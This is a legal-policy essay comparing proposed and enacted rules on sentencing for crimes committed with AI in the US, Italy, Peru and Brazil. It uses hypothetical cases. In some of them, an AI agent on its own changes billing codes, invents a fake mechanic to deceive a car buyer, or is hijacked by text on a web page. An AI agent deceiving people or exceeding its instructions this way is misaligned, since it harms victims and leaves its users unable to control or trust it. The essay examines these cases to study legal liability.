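In a July 2024 letter to the Sentencing Commission, the U.S. Department of Justice asked for the broadest kind of special rule, a sentencing increase for any defendant who used AI while committing an offence, preparing for it, or "in an attempt to avoid apprehension". The increase would go in Chapter 3 of the guidelines, whose adjustments can apply to all kinds of federal crime. The department explained that it would cover unsophisticated uses of AI, which the fraud guideline's increase for sophisticated means does not. It would also apply when using the AI took no special skill.

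A sentencing increase for crimes committed with AI would close a gap, since the special-skill increase doesn't cover a beginner who has an agent write malicious software. The department was particularly worried about cybercrime and election security, where the harm can spread well beyond individual victims. It accepted that the effects of AI needed more study, but it wanted to act early and thought an increase would "send a valuable early signal" to offenders.

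The department did not define AI or say how many offence levels the increase should add. Whatever number the Commission chose, the man in Case A would get the same increase as a man who typed all 1,000 invoices himself and used a chatbot only to check the spelling of the first one. Lisa Monaco had promised longer sentences only for offences that AI made significantly more dangerous, but the increase her department requested had no such limit.

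Including preparation makes the rule very broad. *Disincentivizing 'work smarter not harder'*, Thomas's comment in a student-run law journal, discusses two attacks in the United States on New Year's Day 2025. Before a vehicle explosion in Las Vegas, the attacker had asked ChatGPT about explosives. In New Orleans, the attacker is alleged to have surveyed the area with Meta's AI smart glasses. Both men died, so neither was sentenced, but the questions to ChatGPT would clearly have counted as preparation. The glasses are a harder case, because the wearer can use them as an ordinary hidden camera without using the AI assistant. Thomas thinks the proposed increase could cover lawful but dangerous uses of AI as well as malicious ones.

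White & Case's *DOJ Recommends AI-Specific Sentencing Enhancement* leaves open whether commissioners or courts would accept such a broad rule as just and proportionate. The Commission has not adopted the rule. The best argument for it is that it is simple. A judge would not have to estimate what the AI contributed, and an offender could understand the rule without a lawyer. But it is simple only because it ignores whether the AI added any harm or helped the offender escape.

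Peru enacted a rule of this kind in April 2025, when Law 32314 added the use of AI to the general list of aggravating factors in its penal code. Because the list is general, the rule covers many cases, but it should have a modest effect in each, since factors on the list normally affect where a sentence falls within the existing range and do not raise the maximum.

### Italy's conditional rule

In Italy, using AI aggravates a crime only if the AI made a difference. The Italian Parliament's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), a general law on AI in force since 10 October 2025, added a factor to article 61 of the Penal Code, which lists circumstances that can aggravate almost any crime. According to the text in *Addenda al codice penale*, the factor covers acts committed by means of AI systems when at least one of three conditions is met: the systems were an insidious means (*mezzo insidioso*),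 by their nature or the way the offender used them; using them hindered public or private defence; or using them made the consequences of the crime worse.

Using a cloned voice to ask a grandmother for bail money is a good example of an insidious means. An agent might hinder defence by switching to a new account each time a bank blocks the last one. Negri explains in *New anti-deep fake law* that judges will have to decide case by case, possibly with expert evidence, whether the algorithm helped to catch the victim off guard.

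The increase is at most one third, the usual limit for factors on the list. Basic fraud in Italy carries six months to three years in prison, so the maximum becomes four years, and a sentence of 18 months could rise to 24. The judge can also weigh the factor against any mitigating ones and may then add nothing.

Article 59, another general rule in the code, matters more for AI agents. Under it, an aggravating factor counts against an offender only if he knew about it or was at fault for not knowing. Suppose a man tells an agent to sell a car with a false mileage, and the agent also invents a mechanic who vouches for the car on the phone. If the seller had no reason to expect the fake mechanic, a court should not lengthen his sentence for it. This rule protects users less than the intent requirement in the US fraud guideline, because in Italy carelessness is enough for the factor to count.

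Panattoni (2025), in *Robot-Facilitated Crime*, criticised the same three conditions when they were still in a bill. She argued that they were so broad that judges could increase the penalty whenever AI was involved, whatever it had contributed, and that this would punish people merely for using AI and stigmatise the technology. Her concern about vagueness is fair, particularly for "insidious", but a judge who follows the text has to find more than the use of AI. For example, using a chatbot to correct the spelling in a letter does not deceive anyone or make the loss larger.

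A more serious objection is that Italian law already covered most of this. The aggravating factors in article 61 have long included taking advantage of circumstances that hinder defence and making the consequences of a crime worse. Italy's highest criminal court has applied the older factor on defence to dishonest online sellers, because distance let them hide who they were and kept buyers from inspecting the goods. "Insidious means" comes from the rule on murder by poison. Applying both the old factor and the new one to the same deception would count it twice, and article 68 addresses this by allowing only one increase when one aggravating factor includes another. In many cases, the new factor may therefore only rename an increase that the offender would have received anyway.

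It is also unclear how a court should decide whether AI made the consequences worse. In Case A, each firm lost $600, the same amount it would have lost to a typed invoice. The agent increased the number of frauds, but Italian judges already have a separate rule for sentencing a series of offences committed under one plan. A court could reasonably find that the agent did not worsen the consequences of any single fraud, or that it worsened the consequences of the scheme as a whole. Italy's higher courts do not seem to have interpreted the factor yet. It covers only offences committed since October 2025, so few cases could have reached them.

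An opinion by the Italian Senate's justice committee describes a stricter factor planned in the bill, limited to intentional crimes in which AI had a seriously grave effect on the interest that the offence protects. That would exclude trivial uses more clearly, but judges would have to decide how grave the effect must be.

### Rules for particular crimes

Italy's law also raises the penalty for a few crimes whenever the offender used AI, even if no one shows that the AI made a difference. Apa and Marchisotti (2025), in *Italy enacts comprehensive AI law that establishes human authorship requirement*, report that market manipulation with AI carries two to seven years in prison and a fine of up to €6 million. The same prison term applies to *aggiotaggio*, a related offence of spreading false information to move prices. Using deception to keep someone from voting, or to make them vote against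 their wishes, normally carries one to five years, but two to six if the deception used AI.

The advantage of this design over a general rule is that a legislature can look at the evidence for one crime at a time. Negri reports that Italy's judicial council, in its opinion on the law, called the use of AI current practice in economic crime. For example, fraudsters use automated social media accounts to talk up a share before selling it. In simulated markets, a machine-learning trading program learned on its own to spoof, the crime of which a jury convicted Michael Coscia.

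But even in financial markets, the use of AI is a poor measure of blame. Italy's law uses the European Union's definition of AI, which requires a system to infer how to produce its output. The preamble to the EU's AI Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, as Coscia's programs did. Coscia would therefore escape the increased penalty despite placing hundreds of thousands of deceptive orders, while a trader who used a machine-learning program to place ten would face it.

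Worse, the clause on AI may lower the maximum sentence for market manipulation. The article gives a basic range of one to six years in prison, but a 2005 statute doubled the penalties in the code that contains it. If the doubling applies to the basic offence but not to the AI clause, which Parliament added twenty years later, the maximum is twelve years without AI and seven with it. Traders would then have an incentive to tell the court that they had used AI.

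According to Negri, the judicial council also warned that offenders could let a self-learning system choose even which crime to commit, which would make intent hard to prove. No aggravating factor can solve this problem, because a court can't impose a longer sentence for market manipulation, for example, on a trader it has to acquit.

The bill that Panattoni describes would also have raised penalties for fraud, identity fraud and money laundering whenever the offender used AI. The final law dropped these increases, so the man in Case A would face only the general factor. In the United States, the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn in November 2025, would raise maximum penalties for mail, wire and bank fraud and for money laundering committed with AI. It would also punish people who use AI to impersonate federal officials. The higher maximums would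 make little difference to most defendants. Wire fraud already carries up to 20 years, and the guidelines suggest about three for the man in Case A.

Another bill in Congress, the QUIET Act, would double some penalties for automated calls and texts when the sender uses AI to impersonate someone and intends to defraud or harm people. This is better than a rule about any use of AI, since impersonation is a wrong in itself. However, a caller who imitates the voice himself would face half the penalty for the same lie.

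Brazil has a more careful version. Since April 2025, Law 15.123 has increased the penalty for psychological violence against women by half if the offender used AI "or any other technological resource" to alter the victim's image or voice. The basic range of six months to two years becomes nine months to three years. Because the increase depends on falsifying the victim's image or voice with any technology, it covers a man who makes a humiliating picture with an old photo editor as well as one who uses an image generator, and the law is likely to outlast the current technology.

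A narrow rule can fail because it rarely applies. In 2023, the Sentencing Commission created a two-level increase for dealers who marketed fake pills containing fentanyl as genuine medicine while deliberately avoiding learning the truth. The U.S. Department of Justice told the Commission that courts had applied it to one defendant in its first two months. The department blamed the requirement that the dealer had "represented" or "marketed" the pills as real, because dealers speak in code or rely on the pills' appearance. A rule that requires proof that a user deliberately chose AI for its power to deceive might also rarely apply.

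### Laws against blaming the machine

In September 2026, Kentucky state representative Adrielle Camuel proposed a law confirming that AI is not a person (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Under the proposal, people would not avoid criminal responsibility just because they had used AI to carry out a crime (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*).

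Such a rule can prevent a discount without adding a penalty. Suppose a judge would give a fraudster three years, and his lawyer asks for two because an AI agent picked the victims. If the rule covers sentencing, the judge must reject that argument and give him three years. Under a broad enhancement he might get four. The comparison test supports three, because an offender who picked the same victims himself would get three.

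The rule has to mention sentencing to have this effect. If a law only rules out AI as a defence to a charge, the defendant can't use the argument to win an acquittal, but a judge could still accept it as a reason for leniency after a conviction. Utah's 2024 law has this limit because it deals only with guilt.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is a good model for the wording, although it applies only to civil claims. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation and about what the defendant could have foreseen. If the rival in Case C sued the shop owner, the owner could not argue that the agent had acted on its own, but could still show that he had taken sensible precautions and that a stranger had hijacked the agent.

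A criminal version would need the same protection. "The agent did it" is a poor excuse for someone who ordered a fraud, but it may be important evidence that someone else did not know about it. If the clinic manager in Case B could not tell the jury that the agent had changed the codes by itself, she would struggle to explain why she did not know about the false bills. Excluding that evidence would come close to convicting her without proof of intent.

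Ohio's House Bill 469 is a less careful proposal. According to the Highland County Press, it would make an AI tool's user or developer responsible for any direct or indirect harm the tool causes. The sponsor, Representative Claggett, wants courts to hold the human who transgressed responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". But the shop owner in Case C did not transgress or hide behind anything. The bill may be meant mainly for civil liability. If courts applied it to crimes, it could make the owner responsible for the stranger's break-in.

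Missouri's *HB 1769* would declare AI systems non-sentient and deny them any form of legal personhood. This would block the argument that an agent is a separate offender who takes the blame, but the law already treats AI as software. Denying personhood also doesn't settle which human, if any, is guilty.

Laws of this kind therefore make little formal difference, but they might matter more in practice, given the evidence that people blame delegators too lightly. A judge could read the rule to the jury before it deliberates. The instruction would have to make clear that the user is not automatically guilty, or jurors might shift the agent's share of the blame to the user, as some mock jurors did.

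### New offences

Aggravating factors have no effect when nobody is guilty of an underlying crime, but a legislature can create a new offence. Italy's 2025 law made it a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, to harm someone unjustly by sharing, without their consent, an image, video or voice recording that AI has falsified convincingly. Negri explains that Italian law did not previously punish people who shared fake pornography of adults. The general aggravating factor cannot also raise the sentence for this offence, because Article 61 excludes facts that are already elements of the crime, and the use of AI is one of them.

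Italy's government has gone further. *Intelligenza artificiale* (Rinaldini, 2026) describes a decree, approved by the Council of Ministers on 4 August 2026, that adds article 437-bis to the Penal Code. The article applies to people who design, train, produce, sell or professionally use high-risk AI systems, as defined in the EU's AI Act. They commit an offence if they create a concrete danger by omitting suitable technical safeguards or necessary human oversight. Deliberate omissions carry one to five years in prison if they endanger someone's life or safety, and two to eight if they endanger public safety or the security of the state. Grossly negligent omissions carry a lower penalty.

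The offence could apply to a hospital manager who lets an AI system decide which emergency patients are most urgent and removes the nurse who used to check its decisions. A prosecutor would not have to show that the manager wanted anyone harmed, or that any patient died. Because the offence consists of giving up control, it deals directly with the problem of attenuated intent.

Rinaldini worries about the part on gross negligence. Technical standards change quickly, and even a diligent operator may struggle to predict what a complex system will do. If courts read the provision too broadly, they could in effect impose strict liability, which would conflict with Italy's constitutional principle that criminal responsibility is personal. Maiello (2025), in *Prime riflessioni sulla delega al Governo*, had raised doubts about some of the techniques for creating such offences before the government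 drafted the decree. But the requirement of a concrete danger is a real safeguard, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses gives operators some warning. Rinaldini was writing about the draft sent to Parliament and the changes the government had announced, because the official gazette had not yet published the final text. One of those changes creates a separate rule for professional users who intentionally omit human oversight.

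Panattoni suggests making it an offence to turn robots into weapons. She compares this to computer crime law, which punishes people who distribute malicious software even before anyone uses it. The same approach could apply to someone who sells an agent built to commit fraud. It would be much harder to apply to general-purpose agents, since the same product may send both false invoices and real ones. Panattoni reports that most national experts surveyed by the International Association of Penal Law were sceptical about new offences for robots. They thought that even a self-learning robot should be treated like any other machine.

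### Whether AI deserves its own penalty

*Robot-Facilitated Crime* is one of the few papers to address directly whether crimes committed through machines deserve longer sentences. Panattoni thinks the case for them is strongest for killings and injuries. A robot lets an offender injure people from a distance, perhaps several at once. It can also make the offender harder to identify and reduce the empathy that normally holds people back. She adds that such a crime could damage public trust in robots as well as harm the victim.

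A court can measure most of these effects without a rule about robots, by counting the injured and looking for deliberate concealment, as it would if the attacker had planted a bomb. The argument about trust is more original. In 1982, someone in the Chicago area put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, and seven people died. The murders made people across the country afraid of medicine in general, and Congress made it a federal crime to tamper with consumer products. A person who hacks a hospital's delivery robot and steers it into patients might cause a similar fear. But the wrong would be sabotaging something the public has to rely on, as in the Tylenol murders. The firms in Case A trusted an invoice, and most of them would never learn that an agent had sent it.

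Panattoni does not support heavier penalties for every crime committed with AI. The experts in the penal law association's report accepted that AI might make crimes easier to commit and harder to prosecute, but they did not think this necessarily called for severe penalties and recommended deciding offence by offence. They also pointed out that existing aggravating factors sometimes already apply. Some countries punish drug trafficking more heavily if the offender uses an aircraft, and this covers drones as well as piloted planes.

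Panattoni would treat the use of technology as aggravating only while it is an exceptional and particularly harmful way of committing the crime. She gives the example of stalking, which now happens online so often that doing it online no longer sets an offender apart. If she is right, a sentence increase for using AI will be justified only for a limited time, as the federal increase for using a computer shows. A legislature could make the increase expire after, say, four years unless prosecutors could show that offenders who used AI were still doing more harm than others.

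### Who would get the longer sentences

A definition broad enough to include next year's agents will also include a lot of ordinary software. The EU's definition covers machine-based systems with some degree of autonomy that infer from their input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This includes AI agents, but also phone translation apps and dictation software.

A drafter could instead limit the rule to agents, defined as systems that act over many steps without approval. That would exclude the translation app but create a loophole. An offender could click "approve all" on an agent's list of 1,000 invoices and then argue that he had approved every step. He would get a shorter sentence than the man in Case A, despite knowing slightly more about his own crime.

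A broad rule would also punish similar crimes unequally. Suppose two men run the same romance scam in English, and one uses a chatbot because English is his third language. He would get the longer sentence, although the victims lose the same amount and hear the same lies. An experienced programmer might write his own script to send false invoices, while a beginner would need an agent. The programmer could get the special-skill increase in a US court, so an increase for using AI might bring their sentences closer together. But the programmer would get his increase for using his training to commit a crime, whereas the beginner would get his only because he needed help.

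Differences in how easily AI use can be proved would add to the unfairness. Prosecutors can easily show that an amateur used a commercial agent under his own name, but a professional who ran a model on his own computer may have destroyed the evidence. The longer sentences would then go mostly to offenders who were already easy to catch, which is the opposite of what supporters of the increase intend.

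### What a jury would have to find

In the United States, a drafter also has to decide who will determine whether the offender used AI. In 1994, Charles Apprendi fired shots into the home of a Black family in New Jersey. He pleaded guilty to a firearm offence with a maximum sentence of ten years. The judge then found, on the balance of probabilities, that he had acted out of racial bias, which doubled the maximum under state law, and sentenced him to twelve years. In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), the Supreme Court held this unconstitutional. Any fact that raises the maximum sentence, other than an earlier conviction, must be admitted by the defendant or proved to a jury beyond reasonable doubt. In 2013 the Court extended the rule to facts that raise a mandatory minimum.

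The federal guidelines are exempt from the requirement to prove facts that increase a sentence to a jury, because they are advisory and do not change the legal maximum. If the Commission had adopted the Justice Department's proposed increase, a judge could have applied it using the ordinary standard of proof at sentencing. Under the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, by contrast, prosecutors who wanted a sentence above the old maximum would have to charge the use of AI and prove it to a jury.

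Jurors can easily decide whether a man used an agent, especially if prosecutors have his account records. They will find it much harder to decide whether the agent made the crime significantly worse, because they would have to imagine how he would have done without it. Legislators who want convictions may therefore be tempted to base the rule on use alone, although the effect is what matters. The rule could instead depend on plain facts that reflect the effect, such as whether the offender tried to cheat more than 500 people. A jury could decide that from the list of invoices, and the rule would apply equally to someone who had typed them himself.

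### Cases A, B and C under each rule

Suppose each rule applied where the crime took place.

| Rule | Case A: false invoices | Case B: the clinic manager, if convicted | Case C: the hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase for any use of AI | Longer sentence | Longer sentence | Nothing for the owner, longer for the stranger |
| Italy's general factor | Longer if the agent deceived the firms, hindered their defence or made the harm worse | Longer if, for example, the agent hid the pattern from the insurer and she should have known | Nothing for the owner, probably longer for the stranger |
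| Italy's rules on markets and political rights | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| US bill on AI-assisted fraud | Higher maximum | Higher maximum if prosecutors charge wire fraud | No effect, because the crime is hacking |
| Italy's new safety offence | No effect | No effect, because false bills endanger nobody's safety | No effect |
| Rule against blaming AI, covering sentencing | No discount and no increase | No discount, but she can still argue that she did not know | The owner is still not guilty |

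The broad increase treats the man and the manager alike, although he chose an agent to commit fraud and she installed one to do lawful work. The stranger's position is less certain than the table suggests. He never ran an agent, so his lawyer could argue that he did not "use" AI and only wrote text on a web page. A court would probably reject this argument, since the text was useless without an agent to read it.

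In Case B, prosecutors could use the US bill to threaten the manager with a higher maximum penalty unless she pleaded guilty to another crime. The bill does not list health care fraud, but prosecutors can often charge the same false billing as wire fraud.

Only the rule against blaming AI gives the result that the comparison test supports in all three cases. It does not address harm that ordinary sentencing misses, such as the theft of personal data, but changing the general rules would address that better. Italy made a similar change in 2024, a year before its AI law, when it raised the penalty for fraud committed at a distance through computer tools that can hinder identification. That rule is flawed because it does not clearly require the offender to have chosen the tools in order to hide. But it applies whether or not the tools use AI, so a court does not have to decide what counts as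 AI.

### Questions for a drafter

Anyone who still wants to write a special rule would have to settle at least the following:

1. What harm do the present rules fail to count, and does the same gap exist when the offender works by hand?
2. Which systems does the rule cover? Coscia's fixed trading programs and a phone's translation app are useful tests of any definition.
3. Is using AI enough, or must it have made the crime worse? If it must, is the comparison with a typical offence or with what this offender could have done alone?
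4. What did the user have to know about the agent's methods? The rule could require intent, as the US fraud guideline does for sophisticated means, or accept carelessness, as Italy does.
5. Which existing increases may a judge not apply to the same facts? Loss, number of victims and obstruction are the likeliest to overlap.
6. Does the rule change the recommended range or the legal maximum, and will a judge or a jury find the facts?
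7. If the rule bars a defendant from blaming the agent, does it cover sentencing as well as guilt, and can the defendant still use the agent's behaviour to show what they knew?
8. When does the rule expire, and what evidence would justify renewing it once most offenders use AI?
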